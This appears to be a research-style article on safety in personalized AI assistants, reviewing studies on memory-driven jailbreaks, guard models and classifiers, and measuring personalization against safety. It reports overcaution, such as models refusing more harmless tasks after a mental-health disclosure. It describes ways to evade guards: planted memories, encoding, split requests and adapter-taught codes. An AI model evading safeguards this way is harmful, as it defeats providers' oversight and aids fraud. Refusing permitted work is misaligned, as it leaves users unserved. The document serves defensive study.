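In June she asks for help filing an insurance claim for water damage that never happened. The system converts her request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares it with the lists for her stored notes, and retrieves the closest matches. The March note ranks high because it also concerns a leak and an insurer, so the system adds it to the prompt above her request.

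Memory is useful because the model can treat a note as both information and a preference. If Marta were asking about the real leak, the model could write about the kitchen ceiling without asking which room she meant, and it could leave out the warnings.

The note doesn't authorize a false claim, but the model might mistake it for permission. Marta has a real leak and an open claim, so a letter about more damage seems legitimate, and she has already said she doesn't want objections.

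Giving the note only user-level authority handles the preference, because a wish for no warnings can't override the provider's rule against helping with fraud. It may not handle the mistaken permission, because the note changes the model's estimate of how likely the request is to be fraud without instructing the model to break the rule.

### Text saved from web pages and tools

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The last line of the article is an instruction to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The model should write the summary, point out the odd line and ask whether the user meant it.

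A memory system could undo this caution. If it processed the same message and saved a note that Marta wants such emails forwarded, the note would appear in the prompt a month later with no sign that it came from a web page. It would look like her own wish and so gain her authority, just because it had been stored.

The provider can prevent this by storing a source label with each memory, recording who supplied the text, when, and whether the model inferred it. A note based on several sources should get the lowest authority among them:

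a(note) = min[a(source 1), …, a(source n)]

A note that combines Marta's own words with web pages or tool output gets the lower authority of the two, which is none. The model may still use the note as information, but shouldn't follow instructions in it. The same applies to the model's guesses about Marta, because its own messages have no authority either.

A system can easily lose labels when it rewrites its notes. Amem, another system in the study, updates the descriptions of old memories as new information arrives, so a web page saved in June could alter the note from March. MemU keeps the original material along with the notes and summaries extracted from it, which makes it easier to trace a statement to its source.

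The provider should also keep the label separate from the text. In OpenAI's message format, the application sets the role of each message, so a line on a web page that claims to come from the user can't change the role. The model still has to respect the label, and even a perfect label wouldn't settle Marta's case, because the note about her ceiling did come from her.

### How harmless memories make requests look legitimate

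Guo and colleagues studied intent legitimation using such truthful notes. They took long, harmless dialogue histories for ten simulated people and had each memory system write and retrieve its own notes. The 750 harmful requests came mostly from existing safety tests and covered eight categories. A judge model counted a response as harmful if it accepted the request's premise and gave details someone could act on. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators 96.3% of the time on a sample of 160 responses.

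The financial category, which includes fraud and tax evasion, is closest to Marta's request. These are the attack success rates, with the range across the five memory systems:

| Model | Financial, no memories | Financial, with memories | All categories, no memories | All categories, with memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 20.1–26.1% | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 14.2–19.3% | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
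| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 8.0% | 13.9–20.2% | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% | 8.4–17.5% | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.0% | 16.4–27.8% | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

Financial requests became more dangerous in all 25 combinations. GPT-4o's rate at least quadrupled with every memory system, even though most of the histories were not specifically about money.

Guo and colleagues suggest that systems with detailed notes do more damage than systems with abstract ones, and cite Mem0 as the safest. Mem0 had the lowest overall rate on four of the five models, but Amem was safer on GPT-4o despite its detailed notes, so a provider can't rely on abstraction to solve the problem.

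The researchers also used a language model to write 1,986 harmful requests that fit the simulated people's lives. In one, the user asks for a hidden compartment in their car's fuel tank, supposedly for storing documents in an emergency. Qwen3-235B-A22B answered these requests about as often as the ordinary harmful ones when it had no memories, but far more often when it had memories from MemOS. The rise was largest for a simulated woman who had lost family and close friends and relied on the assistant for emotional support. The rate was lowest for a simulated man whose conversations were mostly about daily routines.

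To look for the cause, Guo and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding memories moved the activations for harmful requests closer to those for harmless ones. This fits their explanation, but any friendly text might have caused a similar shift. The better evidence is that the themed conversations weakened safety most on requests that matched their theme.

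The study doesn't test whether user-level authority would help. Its template placed the memories in the system prompt, with an invitation to use them when appropriate. Labelling them as Marta's own text might weaken the effect. But the memories contained facts rather than instructions, so a model could give them only user-level authority and still misjudge the request.

The proposed remedy works on that judgement. Before the model responds, an auditing prompt looks for retrieved memories that could make the request seem justified. The system keeps those memories but adds a short reminder not to use personal information to excuse something unsafe. The results for GPT-4o-mini were as follows, with recall measured by an F1 score on questions about past conversations:

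| Memory system | Attack success, before | Attack success, with reminder | Recall, before | Recall, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 28.7% | 19.6% | 44.2 | 44.9 |
| MemU | 28.5% | 19.4% | 34.7 | 34.1 |
| Amem | 29.7% | 24.1% | 30.0 | 24.4 |

With MemOS and MemU, the model ended up safer than it had been without memories (23.1%). Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that intent legitimation was a major cause of the damage. But a reminder that only cancelled the effect of the memories would have brought the rate back to 23.1%, so this one probably also made the model more cautious in general. Giving the same reminder to the model without memories would show how much more cautious it became. The recall test doesn't measure whether the model starts refusing harmless requests, such as help with Marta's real claim. GPT-4o-mini was also the model whose safety the memories had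 damaged least, so these results are little evidence of how the reminder would affect a model like DeepSeek-V3.2.

### When a biography increases refusals

Personal context can also push a model towards refusing. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, tested this with AgentHarm, a set of 176 tasks for agents (models that use tools over several steps). Each harmful task has a harmless counterpart. Yildirim ran the tasks with no biography, with a short biography of a project coordinator who likes films and travel, and with the same biography plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition." A judge model detected refusals and scored how much of each task the agent completed.

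These are some of the refusal rates. The jailbreak is a passage telling the model to be direct and always do what the user asks.

| Model and tasks | No biography | Biography | Biography and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, harmless | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, harmful | 94.3% | 94.9% | 95.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, harmless | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, harmful | 88.6% | 90.3% | 92.0% |
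| Gemini 3 Flash, harmful | 35.2% | 38.1% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, harmful with jailbreak | 26.7% | 33.0% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek 3.2, harmful | 47.7% | 56.8% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek 3.2, harmful with jailbreak | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The agents also completed less of the harmful work. DeepSeek 3.2's average score on harmful tasks fell from 38.9% to 32.1% with the biography and 29.2% with the disclosure. Claude Opus 4.5's refusals, though, rose by 18 percentage points on harmless tasks and only about one point on harmful tasks, almost all of which it already refused, so a user who mentions a mental health condition would mostly get less help with harmless tasks.

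The added effect of the disclosure was usually modest, and some of the differences were no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The models may have treated the disclosure as a sign of vulnerability, or the extra text may have changed how much weight they gave to the rest of the prompt. Yildirim doesn't claim that stigma caused the differences. In a smaller test on three models, sentences about a physical disability or a chronic illness didn't consistently have the same effect.

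These results seem to contradict the intent legitimation study, but the two studies used personal context differently. Yildirim put the same biography before every task, so it rarely gave a reason for the request. A memory system retrieves notes related to the request, which are the ones most likely to make the request seem reasonable. The models and tasks also differed, and Yildirim's biographies were in the user's message instead of the system prompt. A provider that tested its assistant only with a generic profile could conclude that personalization makes it safer, and miss the damage from retrieved memories.

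### Why a learned ranking isn't access control

An operating system never shows a file's contents to a user who lacks permission to open it, however they word the request. A model's learned ranking of instructions gives no such guarantee, because the model processes lower-level text through the same computation as the provider's rules, and training only makes that text less likely to override those rules.

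Yildirim's jailbreak affected models very differently. It was ordinary text in the user's message, much like a custom instruction, so it should not have overridden the models' safety rules. When no biography was included, it lowered refusals on harmful tasks from 47.7% to zero for DeepSeek 3.2 and from 61.9% to 44.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, while Claude Haiku 4.5's refusal rate rose to 94.9%.

GPT 5.2 also refused more with the jailbreak (56.8%, up from 48.9%), but its average score on harmful tasks rose from 10.1% to 23.7%. If the tasks it refused scored zero, its average on the rest rose from about 20% to about 55%. The jailbreak apparently made it more thorough when it complied. A provider that counted only refusals would miss this change.

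Planting misleading memories is easier for a determined user than jailbreaking the assistant. If someone tells the assistant for several weeks that they train fraud investigators, its memory will fill with notes that make requests about fraud look like work. The source labels would correctly show that the user wrote the notes, but not whether they are true. Further training can also weaken the ranking, just as training an adapter on harmless data can weaken refusals. Release tests should therefore include prompts in which a memory or custom instruction conflicts with the provider's rules.

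Some of the protection can come from software instead of the model's judgement. Whenever the assistant can send email or spend money, the provider can leave notes from web pages out of the prompt, so that they can't influence the response. It can also run each request twice, once without memories and once with them, and return the personalized response only if neither run refuses. For GPT-4o in the memory experiments, this would have kept attack success at or below 14.5%, instead of up to 29.3%. The run without memories could often stop after a few words, since refusals usually show at the start of a response.

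The double run would still let through harmful requests that look harmless without the user's history if the model also fails to recognize the harm with it. It would also block some innocent requests that look suspicious without the user's memories. If Marta asks how to describe damage she can no longer photograph, the model may refuse when it runs without the note about her ceiling, and she would get that refusal even though the leak was real.

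## Guard models and output filters shared by all users

Running each request twice doesn't help if the adapted model has lost the ability to refuse. A provider can then add a guard model, a separate classifier that screens the request, the response as it is generated, or both, and then allows the text, blocks it or passes the case on for a closer check. Every user gets the same guard, and Marta's ratings, memories and training data don't change its weights. A shared harm model, used in training or selection, influences which responses the assistant produces, while a guard checks them on their way to the user.

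### Training a guard and setting its threshold

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual design in *Llama Guard*. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on about 10,500 labelled examples. The guard's prompt contains a list of forbidden categories, a conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's. The guard then generates "safe" or "unsafe", followed by any categories the text violates. The probability of "unsafe" as the first word serves as a score.

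During training, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted the categories that an example violated and changed its label to "safe". This taught Llama Guard to apply whatever list of categories it was given, so a provider can change the rules without retraining. On responses from their own test set, which used Llama Guard's categories, the guard's average precision over all thresholds was 0.953 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.769 for OpenAI's moderation tool. But on OpenAI's test data the two were nearly equal, at 0.847 for Llama Guard and 0.856 for OpenAI's tool.

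In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated training data for their classifiers from a "constitution", a written set of rules listing forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals, and permitted content, such as school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes requests and responses for each rule, and other programs translate them, rephrase them or insert them into known jailbreaks. When the rules change, the provider generates new data and retrains the classifiers.

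The provider also has to choose a threshold, the score at which the guard blocks text. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for requests and responses, and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. *PGuard* (2026) likewise sets separate thresholds for requests and responses.

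In automated tests about chemical weapons, the model with classifiers blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers therefore stopped at least 94% of the attempts that the model alone let through. They increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%.

The best-known result from that work comes from an earlier prototype, which an estimated 183 people spent about 4,700 hours attacking. None of their reports answered all ten target questions in even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so this result doesn't show that the later system, with its low refusal rate, is equally robust.

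### Screening the request, the response or both

Screening requests can stop harm before the model generates anything, but it misses requests that look harmless and still draw a harmful response. Sharma and colleagues tested classifiers for both requests and responses on a sample of requests from their red-teaming programme, in which people try to break a system's safeguards. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time with safety training alone, 2% with a request classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers.

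A guard that waits for the whole response before screening it has the most evidence, but it makes the user wait. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard that receives the request at the same time as the assistant and then scores each token as it appears. *SentGuard* (2026) checks each sentence before displaying it, while the model generates the next one.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) also scores every token, and stops a response when one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. By then the user may have seen some of the harmful text, so Lenin and colleagues suggest holding back a short stretch of output for the most severe categories. The software around a guard can also fail. In Sharma and colleagues' red-teaming, a bug let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a response.

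A guard that reads both the request and the response may end up judging only the request. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with 332 requests, each paired with one safe and one unsafe response. The first version of their guard classified both responses correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. It flagged both in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. Nearly all the unsafe responses in its training data were harmful from the first token, so training rarely required the guard to use later tokens. Training on matched pairs and averaging the old and new weights raised the guard's F1 score from 72.8 to 83.6 out of 100. A personalization provider should run this test on any guard before using it, because a guard that judges only the request can't detect that an adapter has changed the response.

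The guard still needs the request, because a letter claiming for an invented leak could be identical to an honest one. Only Marta's request shows that the damage never happened. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers exploited the same gap by telling the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which looked harmless to a classifier that read only the response. The researchers replaced the request classifier with an exchange classifier, which scores the response together with the request as the response is generated.

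### A cheap check first

Running a capable classifier on every exchange takes a lot of computation, so Cunningham and colleagues screen each exchange first with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations the guarded model has already computed. They estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-weight model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate four-billion-weight classifier.

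When the probe's score is high enough, the system sends the exchange to the larger classifier and combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of those it received, which is why the system could work with a probe that raised so many false alarms. The weakness is that an exchange the probe misses never reaches the better classifier.

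Cunningham and colleagues compared these four systems, with compute shown relative to the first. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost | Refusals on real traffic | Serious jailbreaks found | Red-teaming attempts |
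|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small, then large exchange classifier | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The savings are large and plausible. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the model's own computation, which is consistent with 3.5% of the earlier 23.7%, or about 0.8%.

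The gain in robustness is less certain. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Together, the three newer systems give stronger evidence, with 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first system's rate. But the red-teamers' questions and rewards also changed between rounds. Nobody in the paid programme found a jailbreak that got the third system to answer all eight questions, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

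Personal adapters are a problem for the probe because they change the activations it uses as input. In the SaLoRA experiments, a similar classifier became less accurate after LoRA training. Cunningham and colleagues didn't test their probe on adapted models. A provider could run the probe on the base model instead, but the base model would then have to process every exchange a second time, which would cancel most of the savings in computation. A small separate classifier is the safer first stage until someone measures how well a probe works on personalized models.

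### General guards make more mistakes

The Constitutional Classifiers cover a narrow set of very severe harms. Guards that cover many harms do worse on public tests. Over 12,347 responses from six benchmarks, HaloGuard 2.0 missed 19.5% of the harmful ones and flagged 14.3% of the harmless ones. Its average F1 of 83.6 matched the best Qwen3Guard models, which are five to ten times as large, while Llama Guard 3 scored 70.5. HaloGuard 2.0 needs little compute, taking 0.37 milliseconds per token for each response when one H100 processor screened 64 responses at once.

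The rate on Marta's everyday requests should be much lower than 14.3%, which would be intolerable in daily use, because these benchmarks contain many harmless responses to alarming questions. Lenin and colleagues also attributed about a fifth of an earlier version's errors to wrong labels in the benchmarks. But they built part of the training data from the guard's mistakes on these same six benchmarks, so the results are probably better than they would be on new text.

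### What gets through, and how often

Suppose an adapted model answers 30% of harmful requests and the guard catches 95% of those answers. Then

0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5%

of harmful requests get a harmful answer. If the guard misses 20% of this model's answers, the rate is 0.30 × 0.20 = 6%. The second figure may be closer to the truth for an adapter with an unusual style, and a provider that assumed a 5% miss rate for everyone would underestimate the harm fourfold.

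A determined user can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.015)⁵⁰ ≈ 53%

At 6% per attempt it would be about 95%. Real attempts aren't independent. Resending a request that the guard always catches doesn't help, and a wording that gets through once will probably work again.

The provider can reduce these odds by suspending an account after a set number of blocked answers, say three. If the guard misses 5% of the harmful answers the model gives, a user has about a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) of getting at least one past it before suspension. If the guard misses 20%, the chance is about 49%. These figures assume that the model's own refusals don't count towards the three, and a user with several accounts can start again.

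Suspension also catches ordinary users. If the guard wrongly blocks 0.05% of requests, someone who sends 1,000 a year has about a 1.4% chance of three blocks in that time. Among a million such users, that would mean about 14,000 suspensions, mostly of people whose work sounds dangerous. A provider could let old blocks expire, or have someone review the account before suspending it.

Charging for blocked requests is another deterrent. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company tries to disrupt coordinated attacks by billing some requests that its classifiers stop before any output. As of September 2026, it billed them only in the categories with the lowest false-alarm rates, such as biology.

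When a filter flags a request, the system can send it to another model instead of ending the conversation. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes sending flagged requests from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. A false alarm then disrupts the user less, which matters because Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* states that harmless technical work sometimes triggers the safeguards. A personalization provider could similarly send Marta's flagged requests to the base model, without her adapter or memories. She would lose her preferred style for one response, and the base model could still refuse a request that really was harmful.

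A guard that makes attacks unreliable protects better against harms that take many steps. Sharma and colleagues modelled a weapons project as a series of steps, with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to ten in a row is only 0.6%. Marta needs only one good letter for her false claim, so the guard protects her insurer much less.

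### Whether the guard should read the user's profile

Suppose Marta writes, "Add the bedroom carpet to the claim." The guard can't judge this request from its text alone. If her notes record that the leak soaked the carpet, the request is routine paperwork, but if they record that the water never left the kitchen, it looks like fraud. With access to her notes, the guard could allow the request in the first case and stop it in the second.

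But the notes come from Marta's own messages. If she tells the assistant a week earlier that the carpet is soaked, her false claim will look honest to any guard that trusts the profile. Truthful notes may also mislead a guard built from a language model, as they misled assistants in the intent legitimation experiments. The assistant and its guard would then fail on the same requests. Inan and colleagues also warn that text inserted into Llama Guard's prompt might alter or bypass its judgement, and custom instructions would give a determined user a permanent place to put such text.

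None of these studies tests a guard that reads user profiles. The exchange classifier's results support giving a guard the conversation, but they may not apply to profiles. Although users write both, a request usually has to describe what the user wants, while a profile can consist entirely of reasons to trust them.

A cautious provider could score each exchange twice, once without the profile (s₁) and once with it (s₂), and use the higher score:

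s = max(s₁, s₂)

The profile could then make the guard stricter but never more lenient. In the carpet example, the guard could stop the false claim if the notes contradict it, and Marta would gain nothing by planting a story. This approach requires a second run of the guard and causes more false alarms, since either score can trigger a block.

### Unusual styles and private codes

A guard learns what harmful text looks like from its training data, and a model with a personal adapter may write quite differently from that data. Results across languages give some idea of the size of the problem. The multilingual version of HaloGuard missed 4.6% of harmful responses in English and 22.2% in Hindi. Lenin and colleagues add that this guard only partly covers text that mixes languages, which is how many bilingual people write to their assistants. Slang also caused false alarms in their first guard,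 which flagged harmless uses of "coke", "crack" and "shoot".

An adapter can also help hide harmful content from a guard model. In the "food flavorings" attack, the exchange classifier could recover the meaning because the user had to explain the code in the request. A determined user who supplies training data might instead teach the code to the adapter. The request and response would then both look innocent, and the guard would have no access to the weights that store the code. When the obfuscation was done through prompts, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. Training on the code might reduce that loss, though these papers don't test it. The provider probably has the best chance of catching this in the training data, where hundreds of examples with odd substitutions would stand out more than a single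 message does.

### Long responses and divided requests

Guard models have limits on input length. Lenin and colleagues trained theirs on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. For longer responses, they score one stretch at the beginning and one at the end, because an attacker could otherwise put the harmful part after filler. The two stretches cover about twice the training length, so the middle of a very long response would still go unchecked.

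Harm is harder to stop when it is spread over several responses. Sharma and colleagues' red-teamers split harmful tasks into innocent-looking parts and led up to harmful requests over many turns. Suppose a guard scores each exchange separately and blocks those above 0.5. If a user obtains five pieces of a plan, each scoring 0.3, the guard passes all five. Checking the whole conversation helps if it contains all the pieces, but the user can ask for them in different conversations.

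Adding up an account's scores would catch this user, but also a novelist who spends a month on a crime story. A high total is therefore a better reason for a closer look than for an automatic block. A larger model could review the flagged exchanges together. Personal memory makes this kind of review more important, because the assistant can combine pieces from old conversations that the guard treats as unrelated. Lenin and colleagues leave scoring whole conversations to future work.

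### Updating the guard for new attacks

Guards also fall behind as attackers invent new methods. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested an eight-billion-parameter Llama Guard on 100 harmful requests. It caught 72% of the requests when they were written in plain English, 50% when they were placed inside a role-play template, 20% when they were hidden in program code, and 12% when they were encoded in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits.

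Their own guard, which screens only requests, looks for prompts unlike its training data. It converts a prompt x into a list of numbers f(x) and measures the distance to the averages for safe and unsafe training prompts:

d(x) = min over c of √[ (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) ]

Here μ_c is the average for class c (safe or unsafe), and Σ⁻¹ adjusts for how much the training prompts vary in each direction. If d(x) exceeds a cutoff, the system treats the prompt as a possible new attack and updates the guard with LoRA.

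Across ten kinds of jailbreak, AdaptiveGuard took a median of two update steps, each on one prompt, to reach its best detection rate. Llama Guard took four with the same procedure. AdaptiveGuard's F1 score on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%. When Yang and colleagues trained one guard on all ten attacks in sequence, it blocked every test example of each attack right after training on that attack. The test they describe covers only the newest attack each time, although they present the result as evidence that the guard retains what it learned earlier.

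The test also used only flagged prompts that really were attacks. The paper's precision of 96.8% and recall of 95.5% imply that the detector also flagged about 3.5% of ordinary prompts. If one live prompt in 1,000 were a new kind of attack, about 97% of flagged prompts would be false alarms. Training the guard to block every flagged prompt would gradually teach it to refuse people who write unusually. It might refuse Marta, since Yang and colleagues trained it only on prompts shorter than 100 characters. A provider would need a person or a stronger model to confirm each attack before updating the guard.

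Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a similar repair to a deployed system. After someone found a way around the model's safeguards, the company trained a new classifier, which it reports blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. The figure covers one known technique and doesn't predict how well the classifier will handle new ones.

### Where the protection ends

A provider can retrain a user's adapter every month without changing the guard, and an improvement to the guard protects every user. The guard's weights stay the same even when an adapter badly weakens the model's refusals, but its error rate may change because new adapters produce new kinds of text. Tests before release should therefore run the adapter and the guard together.

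All this depends on the provider running the guard. Even if the provider ships the guard with the model, anyone who has the weights can leave it out or delete the line of code that acts on its score.

Even on the provider's servers, a guard covers only the harms it was trained to recognize or that its written rules describe. HaloGuard classifies an insulting response as safe unless it also helps someone do harm. The classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and their rules do not cover false insurance claims. To stop Marta's letter, her provider would need a guard with a rule against fraud, trained on examples that include polite letters to insurers.

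## Measuring personalization gains against retained safety

Any safeguard can look perfect if it removes enough of the personalization. If Marta's provider shrank her adapter to nothing, the adapter could do no harm, but she would gain nothing either. A safety figure therefore means little without a measure of what the user gained, and both measurements can be wrong.

### What to measure

To measure the gain, the provider sets aside some of the user's choices before training and tests the system on them afterwards. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses two measures: how well the system predicts which of two unseen responses the user prefers, and how often the personalized response beats one from the initial model. With fewer than ten answers from a user, its method scored 10% to 15% higher on prediction than a single reward model for everyone. The win rate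 is closer to what Marta would notice, because it compares the responses she would receive.

Marta won't judge thousands of responses, so another model usually has to stand in for her. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), even the best such model picked the response that suited the user less than 76% of the time in every domain. Suppose a scorer is right with probability a, whichever system wrote the better response, and the true win rate is w. Then

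measured win rate − ½ = (2a − 1)(w − ½)

If a scorer identifies the preferred response with accuracy a = 0.75, regardless of which method produced it, a true win rate of 70% appears as 60%. Differences between methods' win rates also shrink by half, so a real difference can become too small to distinguish from noise. A scorer biased toward one method's style is worse, because it can rank the methods in the wrong order.

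The provider also needs to test general ability, because training the adapter on Marta's greetings may have made the model worse at other tasks, such as arithmetic. The provider needs the attack success rate and the rate of wrongful refusals from its release tests. It should also check coherence, meaning whether the responses are readable and address the request.

Some harm depends on who receives the answer. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) defines a class of responses that are safe for most people but risky for a particular group, and *Safe for Whom?* (2025) examines how safety scores for advice change when the judge knows the user's circumstances. A provider should report these failures separately from broken safety constraints, since some requests, such as one for a false insurance claim, are harmful whoever makes them.

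### Drawing the trade-off curve

Each setting of a safeguard, such as a threshold or a penalty weight, produces a gain G and a rate of harmful answers H. Setting b beats setting a if

G_b ≥ G_a and H_b ≤ H_a

and at least one of the two is strictly better. The provider plots every setting, discards those that another beats, and joins up the rest. *PARM* (2025) draws curves of this kind for four methods that balance helpfulness against harmlessness, although its scores come from two shared reward models and not from individual users.

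Vishnubhotla and colleagues provide enough data for a small example. They trained LoRA adapters on four chat models with one to eight billion weights, using five harmless datasets. One was Alpaca, and the other four have answers that a program can check: GSM8K (school maths), ARC (multiple-choice science), Science10k (harder science with reasoning) and BoolQ (true-or-false reading questions). For each model and dataset, they tried two ranks, 16 and 64, and adapted either two kinds of weight matrix or all the linear layers. With five passes through the data, this gave 20 checkpoints for each model and dataset. They then sent each checkpoint 1,840 unsafe requests from four collections and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the responses.

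They also applied Safe LoRA, which projects a finished update using the alignment matrix, and reported both its most accurate and its safest checkpoint. Here are two of the 16 combinations with checkable answers:

| Setting | Llama-8B, GSM8K: accuracy | Llama-8B, GSM8K: harmful | Qwen-8B, Science10k: accuracy | Qwen-8B, Science10k: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.94% | 5.11% | 23.73% | 6.80% |
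| LoRA, most accurate | 68.46% | 6.93% | 77.73% | 5.71% |
| Safe LoRA, most accurate | 67.78% | 3.18% | 75.93% | 9.74% |
| Safe LoRA, safest | 49.73% | 2.50% | 67.80% | 6.57% |

On the Llama model, both Safe LoRA settings beat the untrained model, which drops off the curve and leaves the other three settings on it. Plain LoRA is on the curve only because it correctly answered nine more of the 1,319 maths questions than the most accurate Safe LoRA setting, a difference too small to mean much. On the Qwen model, plain LoRA beats every other setting in the table, including both Safe LoRA settings, so the curve is a single point.

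### Comparing methods at equal gain

Safe LoRA's most accurate setting cut the Llama model's harmful answers by 54% and kept 97% of the improvement in maths. Another setting cut harmful answers by 64%, from 6.93% to 2.50%, but kept only 17% of the improvement. A paper that reported only the 64% cut would be accurate, but it would omit that most of the improvement in maths was lost for a small gain in safety.

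Methods should therefore be compared at the same gain. When no two settings match exactly, the provider can interpolate by sending a random share of requests to one model and the rest to another, which can achieve any point on the straight line between the two settings. On this model and dataset, Safe LoRA gives fewer harmful answers at the same accuracy. Sending 97% of requests to the plain LoRA model and 3% to the untrained one would match Safe LoRA's 67.78% accuracy, but about 6.9% of answers would be harmful, compared with 3.18% for Safe LoRA.

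It doesn't carry over to the others. These are the most accurate settings for all 16 combinations, with accuracy first and harmful answers second, both in per cent:

| Dataset and method | Llama-1B | Llama-8B | Qwen-4B | Qwen-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, LoRA | 35.78 / 11.23 | 68.46 / 6.93 | 72.78 / 8.46 | 76.80 / 7.03 |
| GSM8K, Safe LoRA | 32.68 / 7.23 | 67.78 / 3.18 | 79.08 / 6.94 | 81.58 / 5.86 |
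| Science10k, LoRA | 55.40 / 10.76 | 74.07 / 3.62 | 75.27 / 14.15 | 77.73 / 5.71 |
| Science10k, Safe LoRA | 47.40 / 8.27 | 69.93 / 6.72 | 76.80 / 8.31 | 75.93 / 9.74 |
| ARC, LoRA | 68.64 / 10.65 | 85.60 / 6.51 | 86.89 / 48.74 | 91.00 / 35.76 |
| ARC, Safe LoRA | 67.61 / 4.77 | 85.60 / 5.17 | 85.86 / 5.75 | 91.77 / 18.62 |
| BoolQ, LoRA | 87.31 / 17.14 | 90.81 / 7.78 | 90.06 / 5.18 | 91.31 / 7.10 |
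| BoolQ, Safe LoRA | 86.56 / 17.12 | 90.69 / 10.02 | 89.94 / 5.21 | 90.94 / 8.16 |

Safe LoRA was safer and more accurate than plain LoRA in four combinations, and safer with equal accuracy in a fifth. It was worse on both measures in five, and safer but less accurate in the other six. Some of the differences are negligible. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' table doesn't quite support their statement that Safe LoRA made the Llama models safer but consistently less capable. On Llama-8B, Safe LoRA's most accurate setting was less safe than plain LoRA on two datasets and lost no accuracy on a third.

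The selection also favours Safe LoRA a little. The comparison uses Safe LoRA's safest checkpoint but plain LoRA's most accurate one, and nobody knows whether a slightly less accurate LoRA checkpoint would have been much safer. The lowest of 20 measured harmful rates will also tend to be too low by chance, because a rate of 3% on 1,840 requests has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of requests and reporting its score on another would remove this bias.

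For Marta, a more basic problem is that task accuracy is only a proxy for personal benefit. *UXBench Pro* (2026) compares responses written with and without a user's profile. GPT-5.5 was the only assistant whose profile-based responses won in all five groups of users, but it ranked sixth in overall strength, so a provider that chose the most capable assistant would have missed the one that personalized best.

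### When the judge or the test set misleads

The largest safety gain in the table is Qwen-4B's on ARC, where Safe LoRA cut harmful answers from 48.74% to 5.75%. Much of this gain probably comes from errors by the judge, Llama Guard, which marked many of the adapted model's single-letter responses as unsafe. A model trained on BoolQ gave a similarly incoherent response, answering "FALSE" to a request for a guide to destroying the evidence of a killing, which gives the user no harmful help. Safe LoRA reduced this incoherence on the Llama models. If it did the same for Qwen-4B, it also removed the judge's errors, and the figures don't measure how much real harm it prevented.

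Vishnubhotla and colleagues caught the problem by measuring perplexity, which is how unlikely the text is according to another language model, here GPT-2. The harmfulness measured by Llama Guard rose with perplexity, and they recommend reporting the two together. A fluent response to the wrong question would still pass a perplexity check. A model that can only produce answer letters is also not necessarily safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite evidence that rewriting harmful requests as multiple-choice questions can get around refusals, so such a model needs to be tested in that format.

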